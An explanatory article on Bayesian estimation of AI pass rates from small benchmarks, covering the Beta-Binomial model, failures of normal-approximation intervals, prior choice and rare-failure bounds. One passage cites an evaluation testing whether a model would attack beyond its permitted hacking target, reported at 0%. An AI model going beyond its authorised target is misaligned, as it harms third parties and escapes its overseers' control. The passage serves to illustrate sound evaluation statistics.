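# Estimating AI pass rates from small samples with Beta-Binomial and Beta-Gamma models

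## Why is the observed pass rate not enough when there are only a few dozen tests?

The pass rate of an AI system is the probability that it passes one test of a given kind, such as solving a competition mathematics problem or repairing a fault in a program. Nobody can observe this probability directly, so an evaluator runs the system on a number of tests and infers the rate from the number of passes. With thousands of tests, the inference is easy and the choice of method hardly matters. But quite a few evaluations of AI systems have only about twenty tests, and then the choice matters a good deal.

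The Beta-Binomial model is the simplest Bayesian method for estimating a pass rate. It starts with a probability distribution over possible pass rates and updates it with the observed passes and failures. A larger model adds a Gamma distribution to handle grouped results, such as several attempts at each problem. Both are alternatives to the textbook formula behind most of the error bars that evaluators publish, because that formula goes wrong when there are few tests.

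### From attempts to a count of passes

A task is one problem, and an attempt is one run of the system on it. A scoring rule marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a typical rule, used for a set of very hard mathematics problems. The system submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and it earns 1 point if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong or missing.

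Write θ (theta) for the pass rate. Suppose the system makes n attempts, each with the same probability θ of a pass. Suppose also that the attempts are independent, meaning that someone who already knows θ learns nothing about one result from seeing another. The number of passes, k, then follows the binomial distribution:

P(k passes in n attempts) = C(n, k) × θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k)

Any particular sequence of k passes and n − k failures has probability θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k), and C(n, k) is the number of possible orders. 17 passes in 20 attempts can occur in 1,140 orders.

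A single θ can describe tasks of varying difficulty, provided the evaluator draws the tasks at random and the system attempts each one once. If a system always solves half of the problems of some kind and never solves the other half, it has a 50% chance of solving a randomly drawn problem, and twenty such problems behave like twenty coin tosses. This no longer holds when the system attempts the same task several times, because those results tend to be correlated.

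### Seventeen passes in twenty

Say a system passes 17 out of 20 tests. Its observed pass rate, usually written θ̂ ("theta-hat"), is 85%. This rate describes only those 20 attempts and can easily differ from θ, the system's underlying pass rate on that kind of test.

By the binomial formula, a system with a true pass rate of 85% scores exactly 17 out of 20 only 24% of the time. It scores between 15 and 19 in about 89% of batches, so an evaluator who repeated the test with 20 new tasks should expect an observed pass rate anywhere from 75% to 95%. It passes all 20 tasks in about one batch in 26.

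The evaluator's actual position is the reverse of this, with the count in hand and θ unknown. The same formula shows how probable 17 passes in 20 would be under various pass rates:

| If θ were | Probability of exactly 17 passes in 20 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 1.2% |
| 0.70 | 7.2% |
| 0.80 | 20.5% |
| 0.85 | 24.3% |
| 0.90 | 19.0% |
| 0.95 | 6.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% |

The observed rate of 85% is worth quoting because it is the pass rate that makes the result most probable. But rates of 80% and 90% make the result almost as probable, and we can't rule out even 70%. A buyer who needs a system that works 90% of the time cannot tell from this result whether to buy it.

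NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards institute, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often conflate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. If a system gives the same answers every time and passes 17 out of 20 tests, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 85%, but its generalized accuracy, denoted θ, is still uncertain. NIST notes that two systems may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

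### Why the tests are so few

Many well-known language-model benchmarks contain hundreds or thousands of questions, but the small ones are mostly newer, harder and closer to real work. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives several examples: 15 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), 20 questions in a tool-use test from the software company LangChain, and 75 machine-learning competitions in MLE-bench.

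Test sets are this small mainly because they need expert labour. One dataset of 510 legal contracts, which law students annotated and experienced attorneys reviewed, cost an estimated $2 million, according to Bowyer and colleagues. Very hard problems also need a lot of checking. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the problems in FrontierMath's top tier and removed 7 more, which left 43.

Running the tests costs money too, especially for agents, which are systems that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses only a sample of the tasks in each of its source datasets, because the long inputs make full runs "prohibitively expensive". Some of the 95% intervals on its scores are correspondingly wide, extending up to 14 percentage points either side.

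Some evaluations from 2026 are still small. The AIME benchmark has doubled, but only to 30 problems, because LLM Stats' *AIME 2026* counts both of the year's papers. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests agents on 80 data-analysis tasks with five attempts at each. In *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), agents have to rediscover published research findings by running their own experiments, and the team ran them on 40 tasks. (That benchmark uses a graded score instead of a pass mark, so the binomial model does not fit it directly.) Other evaluations are much larger. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) has 1,845 agent tasks, of which 750 are for evaluation.

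Even that slice consists of 15 categories with 50 tasks each, so anyone who wants the pass rate in one category has only 50 tests. Bowyer and colleagues argue that, for large benchmarks in general, the size of the whole collection does not justify treating each part as a large sample, because results from different sub-tasks do not come from one common distribution.

### The usual error bar

The standard way to attach uncertainty to an observed rate runs as follows. Score each attempt 1 or 0. A single score has variance θ(1 − θ), so the average of n independent scores has variance θ(1 − θ)/n. The central limit theorem (the "CLT" of Bowyer and colleagues' title) implies that for large n this average is approximately normal, with the familiar bell-shaped curve, and a normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. Since θ is unknown, the evaluator puts the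 observed rate in its place. The result is the normal-approximation interval, also known as the Wald interval:

θ̂ ± 1.96 × √( θ̂(1 − θ̂) / n )

The square root is the standard error. For an observed rate of 85%, the interval extends about 18 percentage points on either side with 15 tests, 16 points with 20, 8 points with 75 and 3 points with 500. Halving the width takes four times as many tests.

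An evaluator who reports this interval already does better than most. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers gave any statistics. Arawjo also observes that the available advice addresses large benchmarks and relies on the Wald interval, with almost nothing for people who have fewer than 100 tests.

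With 20 tests the formula gives these intervals:

| Passes in 20 | Observed rate | Normal-approximation 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.000 to 0.000 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.281 to 0.719 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.625 to 0.975 |
| 17 | 0.85 | 0.694 to 1.006 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.854 to 1.046 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.000 to 1.000 |

The top and bottom rows are wrong. A system that passes all 20 tests gets an interval of zero width, as if its pass rate were certain to be 100%. Yet a system with a true pass rate of 90% has a 12% chance of passing all 20, and one with a true pass rate of 95% has a 36% chance. The error arises because the formula uses the observed rate θ̂ in place of the true rate θ. The spread of possible results is zero only if the true rate is exactly 0 or 1, but in small samples the observed rate is often 0 or 1 even when the true rate is not.

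The rows for 17 and 19 passes show a different fault, which is that the interval includes impossible pass rates above 1. A normal curve is symmetrical and has no ends, while the distribution of passes near the top of the scale is lopsided and stops at n. Bowyer and colleagues show that the interval goes above 1 whenever the observed failure rate is above zero but below 1/(1 + n/1.96²), which is about 16% for 20 tests. It follows that with 14 or more tests, the 95% interval goes above 1 when there are one, two or three failures, but never when there are four or more. Similarly, it goes below 0 when there are one, two or three passes. The overshoot gets smaller with more tests but still occurs at these counts.

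Both faults appear in real results. Bowyer and colleagues computed 95% intervals for language models on one of LangChain's 20-question tests, which is described in LangChain's *Benchmarking Agent Tool Use* (2023). The agent has 26 tools, one for each letter of the alphabet, and must "type" a given word by calling the right tools in the right order and then stop. Some of the normal-approximation intervals collapse to a single point, and others extend below 0 or above 1. The same happens with the 15 AIME problems.

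GPT-4 missed one question on another of LangChain's 20-question tests, which involved looking up facts in three linked tables. This result corresponds to the 19-pass row above, where the upper limit is 1.046. LangChain's own charts would not have shown a limit above 1, because their error bars extend only one standard error each way, and for 19 passes the bar ends just below 1.

This problem gets worse as AI systems improve, because their scores move closer to 0% or 100%. OpenAI's 2026 announcement *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model a score of 97.6% on FrontierMath's top tier. Two of the 43 problems are public and normally excluded from scoring, and 97.6% fits 40 passes in the remaining 41. If that is how the score arose, the normal-approximation interval runs from 0.928 to 1.023, even though a pass rate cannot exceed 1. OpenAI also gave the model difficult or impossible hacking tasks to test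 whether it would go beyond the target it had permission to attack, and reports that it did so in 0% of cases. If we count that behaviour as a "pass", the formula gives an interval from 0 to 0 whether there were ten cases or ten thousand.

The approximation that produces zero-width intervals and intervals extending past 1 is also poor at less extreme scores, so withholding the former and trimming the latter would not fix it. When Bowyer and colleagues checked its 95% intervals in simulations, the intervals contained the true rate less than 95% of the time. They do not object to using the formula for thousands of tests, but they deliberately avoid naming a sample size at which it becomes safe.

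### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The Bayesian approach works directly from the table of probabilities for 17 passes in 20, without a bell curve. The prior is a probability distribution over θ that describes what the evaluator thinks before seeing any results. The likelihood is the probability of the actual results under each possible θ, which is what the table lists. The posterior is the distribution over θ after the results are in. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior by the likelihood at each value of θ, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.

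Suppose θ can only be 0.70, 0.85 or 0.95, and the evaluator starts by thinking the three equally likely. The likelihoods of 17 passes in 20 are 0.072, 0.243 and 0.060, which add up to 0.374. Dividing each by that total gives posterior probabilities of 19%, 65% and 16%. The evaluator now favours 0.85 but has not ruled out the other two. The result also depends on the prior. An evaluator who started out thinking 0.70 twice as likely as each of the others would give it a posterior probability of 32% instead of 19%.

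θ can be any number between 0 and 1, so the prior has to be a curve. The Beta distribution is a family of curves that reduces the multiplication to adding passes and failures. The posterior curve gives the evaluator a 95% credible interval, a range that contains θ with 95% posterior probability. The usual choice leaves 2.5% of the probability on each side. The interval cannot extend past 1 because the curve stops there. It also doesn't shrink to a point after 20 passes in 20, as long as the prior spreads its weight over the whole range, because rates such as 0.90 and 0.95 could plausibly have produced that result and so keep some of their probability.

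The normal-approximation interval is a confidence interval, so its 95% describes the procedure that produced it. If evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh tests, 95% of the intervals they computed should contain the true θ. Any one interval, such as 0.694 to 1.006, either contains θ or doesn't, and the 95% is not the probability that it does. Most readers want that probability, and Bowyer and colleagues remark that people commonly misread confidence intervals as giving it. A credible interval does give it, but only for someone who accepts the prior.

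The labels are not always reliable. Arawjo, for example, uses "confidence interval" throughout for simplicity, but acknowledges that some of the recommended intervals are technically credible intervals. Both kinds can still be compared by simulating evaluations with a known θ and counting how often each interval contains it.

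## How does a Beta prior turn passes and failures into an estimate?

A Beta distribution has two positive parameters, a and b. Its density at a pass rate θ is

f(θ) = θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b − 1) / B(a, b)

The density is the height of the curve, and the area under the curve between two pass rates is the probability that θ lies between them. B(a, b), the beta function, is a constant that makes the total area 1. When a and b are positive whole numbers, it equals (a − 1)! × (b − 1)! / (a + b − 1)!.

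The mean is a/(a + b), so it depends on the ratio of a to b. For a given mean, a larger total a + b makes the curve narrower. Beta(8, 2) and Beta(80, 20) both have a mean of 0.8, but their standard deviations are 0.12 and 0.04. In Beta(1, 1), both exponents are zero, so the curve is flat and every pass rate is equally likely. The examples below start from this uniform prior, though an evaluator can choose other values of a and b.

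### Multiplying the prior by the likelihood

Suppose the prior is Beta(a, b) and the system passes k of n attempts. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by the binomial probability of that result:

[ θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b − 1) / B(a, b) ] × [ C(n, k) × θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k) ]

Both brackets contain a power of θ and a power of 1 − θ, and multiplying powers of the same quantity adds their exponents. B(a, b) and C(n, k) do not depend on θ, so they affect only the height of the curve, which the rescaling will fix anyway. What remains is

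θ^(a + k − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b + n − k − 1)

This has the same form as the Beta density, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b. Only one constant can bring the area under it to 1, and that constant is already known: 1/B(a + k, b + n − k). So the posterior is

Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

Updating the prior only requires adding the passes to a and the failures to b. With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), 17 passes in 20 attempts give Beta(1 + 17, 1 + 3), or Beta(18, 4). A prior is called conjugate when the posterior always belongs to the same family, as it does here.

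Because real passes and failures add to a and b, statisticians call the prior's parameters pseudo-counts, though they need not be whole numbers. A Beta(8, 2) prior has the same effect on the posterior mean as eight earlier passes and two earlier failures. The uniform prior counts as one pass and one failure in this sense, which may seem odd for a prior that favours no pass rate over any other. These two pseudo-counts shift the posterior mean but not the peak of the curve. With 17 passes and 3 failures, the posterior is Beta(18, 4), which peaks at 17/20, the observed rate.

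Because C(n, k) cancels, an evaluator who knows only that the system passed 17 of 20 tests gets the same posterior as one who has the full list of results in order.

### The posterior mean and variance

The mean of the posterior is (a + k)/(a + b + n). Splitting the fraction shows that it is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate:

posterior mean = (a + b)/(a + b + n) × a/(a + b) + n/(a + b + n) × k/n

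The weight on the prior is (a + b)/(a + b + n). For 17 passes in 20 with a uniform prior, that is 2/22, or 9%. The posterior mean is therefore 18/22 = 0.818, which is 9% of the way from the observed rate of 0.85 to the prior mean of 0.5.

*Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition entry based entirely on this average. The task was to predict how often an AI system would succeed on a new benchmark after seeing at most 31 of its results there. The entry took its prior mean from public evaluations and fixed a + b at 2, so after n results the prior has a weight of 2/(n + 2), which is 100% before any results, 40% after three and 6.1% after 31. On 79 pairs of systems and benchmarks, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 or 0) fell from 0.253 with no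 results to 0.174 with 31.

The variance takes one more step. For a Beta(a, b) distribution, the average of θ² is a(a + 1)/[(a + b)(a + b + 1)]. Subtracting the square of the mean and simplifying leaves ab/[(a + b)²(a + b + 1)]. If m is the posterior mean, the posterior variance is therefore

m(1 − m)/(a + b + n + 1)

For Beta(18, 4), the variance is 0.818 × 0.182/23 = 0.0065, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.080. The formula closely resembles the θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n used in the normal-approximation interval. But unlike θ̂, m can never be exactly 0 or 1 when a and b are positive, so the variance is never zero.

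More results usually make the posterior narrower, but Ergun and colleagues point out that a surprising one can make it wider. After 20 passes in 20 tests, the standard deviation is 0.043. If the 21st test is a failure, it rises to 0.058, because the mean moves towards 0.5, where m(1 − m) is larger. On average, though, another test reduces the variance. Under the model, the expected variance after one more test is the current variance multiplied by t/(t + 1), where t is the current sum of the two Beta parameters. With t = 22, the expected reduction is about 4%.

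### Results that arrive in batches

Suppose the 20 tests come in two batches, with 9 passes in the first ten and 8 in the second. The first batch turns Beta(1, 1) into Beta(10, 2). Using that posterior as the prior for the second batch gives Beta(18, 4), the same as updating once on all 20 results. This works for any split, because k₁ passes followed by k₂ passes add k₁ + k₂ to a, and failures add to b in the same way. An evaluator can update after every test, or stop and resume later, and needs to store only the current values of a and b.

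The same arithmetic lets an evaluator carry over results from a pilot study, provided the system and the kind of test have not changed. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) describes a software library, Scorio, with an optional input for these results.

Batch updating relies on the original prior staying fixed. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a method for deciding when an evaluator has run enough attempts, in which the prior changes with the data. The prior's two parameters are γ × θ̂ and γ × (1 − θ̂), each with a minimum of 0.5, where θ̂ is the pass rate observed so far and γ shrinks exponentially as attempts accumulate. The posterior from one batch cannot serve as the prior for the next, because it includes a prior that the method has since replaced, so the program has to go back to the full counts. The method also uses the results twice, in the prior and again in the likelihood. The paper argues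 that the prior has a negligible effect by the time the interval is narrow enough to stop testing. That is reasonable for a long run of attempts, but less so for the first few.

### Equal-tailed and highest-density intervals

The usual 95% credible interval is equal-tailed, meaning that it leaves out 2.5% of the probability on each side. The main alternative, a highest-density interval, contains the pass rates where the curve is highest, which makes it the shortest interval that holds 95% of the probability.

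For Beta(18, 4) they come out as follows:

| Interval | Range | Width | Probability left below | Probability left above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed | 0.637 to 0.946 | 0.309 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Highest-density | 0.660 to 0.959 | 0.299 | 4.0% | 1.0% |

The normal-approximation interval for the same result was 0.694 to 1.006. Both credible intervals begin lower and stop short of 1.

When the posterior is symmetrical, as it is after 10 passes in 20, the highest-density and equal-tailed credible intervals are the same. They differ more as the observed rate nears 0 or 1, because the curve becomes lopsided, and they differ most when every test passes. The posterior after 20 passes in 20 is Beta(21, 1), which rises until θ = 1. Its highest-density interval is 0.867 to 1, while its equal-tailed interval is 0.839 to 0.999, which leaves out the highest pass rates, where the curve is highest.

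That is a reason to prefer the highest-density interval for perfect or near-perfect scores. The equal-tailed interval, however, is easier to compute and remains equal-tailed after a change of scale. An evaluator who wants the odds of a pass, θ/(1 − θ), can convert the two endpoints and still have 2.5% of the probability on each side. The highest-density interval for θ does not generally convert into the highest-density interval for the odds. Bowyer and colleagues use equal-tailed intervals in their main experiments and try highest-density intervals in an appendix.

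SciPy, a standard Python library for scientific computing, has the Beta distribution built in:

```python
from scipy.stats import beta

passes, tests = 17, 20
posterior = beta(1 + passes, 1 + tests - passes)

posterior.mean()          # 0.818
posterior.std()           # 0.080
posterior.interval(0.95)  # equal-tailed: 0.637 to 0.946
posterior.sf(0.90)        # probability that θ exceeds 0.90: 0.152
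```

The last line is for a buyer who needs a system that works at least 90% of the time. With a uniform prior and 17 passes in 20, the probability that the system is that good is about 15%. Many decisions depend mainly on this probability, which the observed rate and its error bar do not provide.

To get a highest-density interval, a program can try different splits of the excluded 5% between the two ends and keep the shortest interval.

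If GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score did come from 40 passes in 41, the same code gives it an equal-tailed interval of 0.874 to 0.994, whereas the normal approximation went up to 1.023.

### When every test passes

A perfect score, which defeats the normal approximation, is the easiest case for the Beta posterior and needs no software at all. With a uniform prior and n passes in n tests, the posterior is Beta(n + 1, 1), whose density is (n + 1) × θ^n. The area under this curve from a threshold t up to 1 is

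P(θ > t) = 1 − t^(n + 1)

After 20 passes in 20, the probability that θ exceeds 0.9 is 1 − 0.9^21, or 0.89. After 30 in 30 it is 0.96. To find how many straight passes are needed for a given level of confidence, increase n until t^(n + 1) is small enough:

| Pass rate to exceed | Straight passes for 95% probability | Straight passes for 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 28 | 43 |
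| 0.95 | 58 | 89 |
| 0.99 | 298 | 458 |
| 0.999 | 2,994 | 4,602 |

For 95% probability and a high threshold, the number of passes needed, with no failures, is roughly 3 divided by the highest failure rate the evaluator will tolerate. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 passes, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000. With a uniform prior, a benchmark of 20 or 50 tasks, each attempted once, is far too small to show this level of reliability, even if the system passes every task.

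The formula also distinguishes ten cases without any forbidden behaviour from ten thousand, which the normal approximation cannot do. After ten such cases, an evaluator can be 95% sure only that the true rate of the behaviour is below 24%, but after ten thousand the limit falls to 0.03%.

If a system's true pass rate θ is 0.9, it has a 12% chance (0.9^20) of passing 20 tests in a row. After 20 straight passes, the posterior probability that θ is below 0.9 is 11% (0.9^21) under a uniform prior. The 12% is calculated for a known pass rate, so it isn't the probability that the pass rate is below 0.9. The two figures are close here only because the uniform prior makes the exponent 21 instead of 20. The classical test uses the first kind of probability and requires 299 straight passes to show at the 95% level that θ exceeds 0.99, one more than the Bayesian calculation.

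A single failure makes a large but limited difference. If the 21st test fails, the probability that θ exceeds 0.9 drops from 0.89 to 0.66. *From Hume to Jaynes* (Costa, 2025) contrasts this gradual change with a "confidence" method descended from the work of the statistician R. A. Fisher, which places full confidence in θ = 1 after any unbroken run of successes and none after the first failure.

With a Beta prior, no number of passes can show that a system never fails. The posterior is a continuous curve, so any single value of the pass rate θ, including 1, has probability zero. Costa describes an alternative from Harold Jeffreys, who put half of the prior probability on θ = 1 exactly and spread the rest evenly. After n straight passes, the probability that θ is exactly 1 is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is already 95% after 20 passes, which would be hard to believe for most AI systems. Costa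 objects that the prior probability placed on θ = 1 is arbitrary and cannot be determined from the data.

### Forecasting the next tests

Sometimes the practical question is how the system will do on its next few tests. For a single test, the answer is the posterior mean, since that is the average of θ over everything the evaluator still considers possible. With a uniform prior, the probability that the next test passes is

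(k + 1)/(n + 2)

This is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. After 20 passes in 20 attempts, it gives an estimated pass rate of 21/22, or about 95%. In his best-known example, which the blog post *The sun always rises?* (2009) quotes, Laplace assumes that the sun has risen every day for 5,000 years of recorded history, or 1,826,213 days. The rule then gives odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that it will rise tomorrow.

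The chance that the next 20 tests all pass is not 21/22 multiplied by itself 20 times, which would be 39%. Each further pass is also evidence about θ and raises the probability of the one after. The correct product is

21/22 × 22/23 × 23/24 × … × 40/41

Almost everything cancels, leaving 21/41, or about 51%. So a system that has passed all 20 tests has only about an even chance of passing 20 new ones. After n passes in n tests, the probability that the next r tests all pass is (n + 1)/(n + r + 1), which approaches zero as r grows. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2024), call this result for universal generalisations "apparently counterintuitive": the rule can make the next success almost certain while giving endless success zero probability.

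To forecast any number of passes, take the binomial probability of j passes in r future tests and average it over the Beta distribution for θ:

P(j passes in r tests) = ∫ C(r, j) × θ^j × (1 − θ)^(r − j) × f(θ) dθ

The powers combine exactly as they did in the update, and the integral of the combined curve is a beta function. The result is the Beta-Binomial distribution:

P(j passes in r tests) = C(r, j) × B(a + j, b + r − j) / B(a, b)

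Here a and b are the parameters of the current distribution for θ, so an evaluator with results in hand uses those of the posterior. After 17 passes in 20 they are 18 and 4. The table compares the resulting forecast for 20 new tests with a forecast that treats the observed rate of 0.85 as if it were the true one:

| Passes in the next 20 | Binomial with θ fixed at 0.85 | Beta-Binomial with a = 18, b = 4 |
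|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.9% | 5.9% |
| 19 | 13.7% | 12.8% |
| 18 | 22.9% | 16.9% |
| 17 | 24.3% | 17.3% |
| 16 | 18.2% | 15.2% |
| 15 | 10.3% | 11.8% |
| 14 or fewer | 6.7% | 20.2% |

Under the Beta-Binomial forecast, a score of 14 or below on the next 20 tests should happen about one time in five. An evaluator who relies on the observed rate will find such a score rather surprising and might conclude that the system has got worse, because the binomial forecast includes only the chance variation in those 20 tests. The Beta-Binomial also includes the uncertainty about θ that remains after the first 20.

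The variance of the Beta-Binomial is r × m(1 − m) × (a + b + r)/(a + b + 1), where m = a/(a + b). The last factor is the ratio of this variance to that of a binomial with pass rate m, and in this example it equals 42/23, or about 1.83. Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion, and it also makes the distribution useful when a system attempts each task several times.

People use the name "Beta-Binomial" both for this distribution of counts and for the whole model, which combines a Beta prior on θ with a binomial likelihood. In that model, the posterior for θ is a Beta distribution, and the forecast for future passes is a Beta-Binomial distribution. Bowyer and colleagues call the model "Beta-Bernoulli", after the Bernoulli distribution, which describes a single pass or fail, but the posterior is the same.

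### From Bayes to "conjugate"

Thomas Bayes worked out the uniform-prior case in *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances* (1763), which Richard Price sent to the Royal Society after Bayes's death. Bayes imagines throwing a ball onto a level square table, where it is equally likely to stop anywhere, and drawing a line through the place where it stops. The position of the line represents θ. Someone then throws another ball n times and counts how often it lands on one side of the line. Given p landings on that side and q on the other, Bayes shows that the probability of the line lying between two points is the area between them under the curve x^p × (1 − x)^q, divided by the whole area under the curve. In modern notation, this is a Beta(p + 1, q + 1) posterior.

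Most rates, including an AI system's pass rate, are not set by throwing a ball, so Bayes needed an argument for using the same curve elsewhere. His essay argues that if we know nothing about an event, we have no reason to expect one number of successes in n trials more than another. A uniform prior fits this because, with a = b = 1, the Beta-Binomial formula gives every count from 0 to n the same probability, 1/(n + 1).

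Price added an appendix of worked examples that starts with unbroken runs of success. After p successes and no failures, he gives odds of 2^(p + 1) − 1 to 1 that the event is more likely than not, which is the all-pass formula with t = 1/2. Twenty straight passes give odds of about two million to one. These odds sound far more impressive than an 89% probability that θ exceeds 0.9, but both come from the same posterior.

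Price recommended Bayes's solution because it is complete "in those cases where information is most wanted", namely when successes or failures are few. Abraham de Moivre had already published an approximation for very large numbers of trials, an ancestor of the normal approximation, but it was of little use in those cases. In 1763, Bayes's solution was hard to compute for large counts. For 1,000 blanks and 100 prizes in a lottery, Price reported that the exact sum would take "immense labour" and used an approximation instead, though a computer can now calculate the sum with one function call.

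The term "conjugate" came much later. *A Compendium of Conjugate Priors* credits Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer with first formalising such families of priors, in a 1961 book on decision theory. A family is usually called conjugate if updating any prior in it gives another member of the family. Diaconis and Ylvisaker (1979), in *Conjugate Priors for Exponential Families*, show that this definition is broader than it seems, since multiplying every Beta density by the same positive, bounded function of θ and rescaling gives a new family that also satisfies it.

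Diaconis and Ylvisaker prove that if the posterior mean is a straight-line function of the number of passes for every number of tests, then the prior must be a Beta distribution, unless it puts all its probability on a single pass rate. An evaluator who always estimates pass rates by averaging a prior guess with the observed rate, using weights that depend only on the number of tests, is therefore either implicitly using a Beta prior or following a rule that no prior on the pass rate can justify.

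## Which prior should be used, and how much does it change the answer?

A Beta prior needs values for a and b. Evaluators with no particular expectation about a system usually pick one of three symmetrical defaults: the uniform prior Beta(1, 1), the Jeffreys prior Beta(½, ½) or the Haldane prior Beta(0, 0). For 17 passes in 20 tests, the choice hardly matters:

| Prior | Posterior | Mean | 95% equal-tailed interval |
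|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Beta(18, 4) | 0.818 | 0.637 to 0.946 |
| Jeffreys | Beta(17.5, 3.5) | 0.833 | 0.651 to 0.956 |
| Haldane | Beta(17, 3) | 0.850 | 0.669 to 0.966 |

The endpoints move by at most about three percentage points, in an interval about 30 points wide. The choice of prior matters much more when failures are very rare, or when the evaluator replaces the default with a prior built from earlier results.

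### The reasoning behind the three defaults

The standard objection to Bayes's argument for the uniform prior is that a prior that is flat on one scale is not flat on another, and knowing nothing about the pass rate doesn't determine which scale to use. Suppose an evaluator cares about the chance of two passes in a row, θ². A flat prior on θ favors low values of θ², giving it a 50% chance of being below 0.25. A flat prior on θ² corresponds to Beta(2, 1) on θ and leads to a slightly different posterior from the same results.

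Harold Jeffreys's rule removes this ambiguity. *Theory of Probability revisited* (2008) recounts that his book *Theory of Probability* states a general principle for deriving a prior from the sampling distribution. The rule makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the results distinguish between neighbouring values of the parameter. For n attempts, the Fisher information about θ is n/(θ(1 − θ)), so the prior is proportional to θ^(−½) × (1 − θ)^(−½), which is the shape of Beta(½, ½). If the evaluator switches from θ to another quantity φ, the information is multiplied by (dθ/dφ)². Its square root is therefore multiplied by |dθ/dφ|, the same factor by which any probability density changes when the scale changes. As a result, the rule gives the same prior whether the evaluator works with θ, θ² or the odds.

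The resulting curve is U-shaped and rises to infinity at 0 and 1. It puts 41% of its probability on pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20% for the uniform prior. That can be realistic. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (Stephenson, Newcombe and colleagues, 2026) tries the Jeffreys interval, among others, on game-playing agents, most of which nearly always win or nearly always lose a given game. A drawback is that the prior also depends on the testing plan, so two people with identical results could report different posteriors. An evaluator who planned to stop at the third failure, instead of after 20 tests, would get Beta(½, 0) from the same rule.

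The Haldane prior is proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is flat on the scale of log-odds, ln(θ/(1 − θ)). It adds no pseudo-counts, so the posterior mean equals the observed rate. However, the area under its curve is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution. The posterior is a proper distribution once there is at least one pass and one failure. After 0 or 20 passes in 20, where the normal approximation also fails, the area under the posterior curve is still infinite, so there is no mean or interval to report.

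### How quickly the prior loses its influence

The uniform prior has a weight of 2/(n + 2) in the posterior mean, and the Jeffreys prior has half as many pseudo-counts and a weight of 1/(n + 1). The table also shows how far the uniform prior pulls the estimate down when the observed rate is 90%:

| Tests | Weight of uniform prior | Weight of Jeffreys prior | Pull of uniform prior at 90% | Standard error at 90% |
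|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 9% | 6.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 30 | 6% | 3% | 2.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 100 | 2% | 1% | 0.8 points | 3.0 points |

The prior's effect on the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, while the standard error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. By 100 tests, the choice of default prior changes the estimate by less than a third of a standard error.

### When the system never fails

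This reassurance does not extend to rare failures. Suppose a system has no failures in 20 tests, and the evaluator wants the failure rate, 1 − θ:

| Prior | Mean failure rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.045 | 0.133 |
| Jeffreys | 0.024 | 0.090 |
| Haldane | none | none |

With no failures in n tests, the posterior mean failure rate is b/(a + b + n), where b comes entirely from the prior. The value of b is 1 for the uniform prior and ½ for Jeffreys. Both estimates approach zero as the system passes more tests, but the uniform prior's estimate is about twice the Jeffreys estimate whether the system has passed 20 tests or 20,000. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, point out that small enough values of a and b bring the upper bound on the failure rate arbitrarily close to zero.

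The choice of prior can change how much testing is needed. The traditional rule of three sets the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 3/n after n tests without a failure. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) shows that, among common non-informative priors, only the uniform prior and one due to Zellner agree with this rule. The Jeffreys prior gives a bound closer to 1.9/n. To be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs only about 190 consecutive passes with a Jeffreys prior, compared with 298 with a uniform prior. Tuyl and colleagues favour the uniform prior as a default. That seems right for a safety claim, if only because it requires more testing than the Jeffreys prior.

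Winkler and colleagues reject all the default priors because a symmetric prior puts half its probability on failure rates above 50%, and hardly anyone about to deploy a system believes it is that likely to fail. Their main example is a new contrast agent for medical scans. The old agent caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. They instead use Beta(0.042, 27.96), chosen to have a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a serious reaction, its upper bound is 0.11%.

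That is a large gain from two modest-looking judgements, and it deserves some suspicion. The same Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior gives about a 66% probability that the risk is below one in a million. Nobody specified that probability, which comes from fitting a Beta distribution to two numbers, and few doctors would accept it. Anyone who builds a prior this way should check what else it implies, particularly near zero, where the result is most sensitive.

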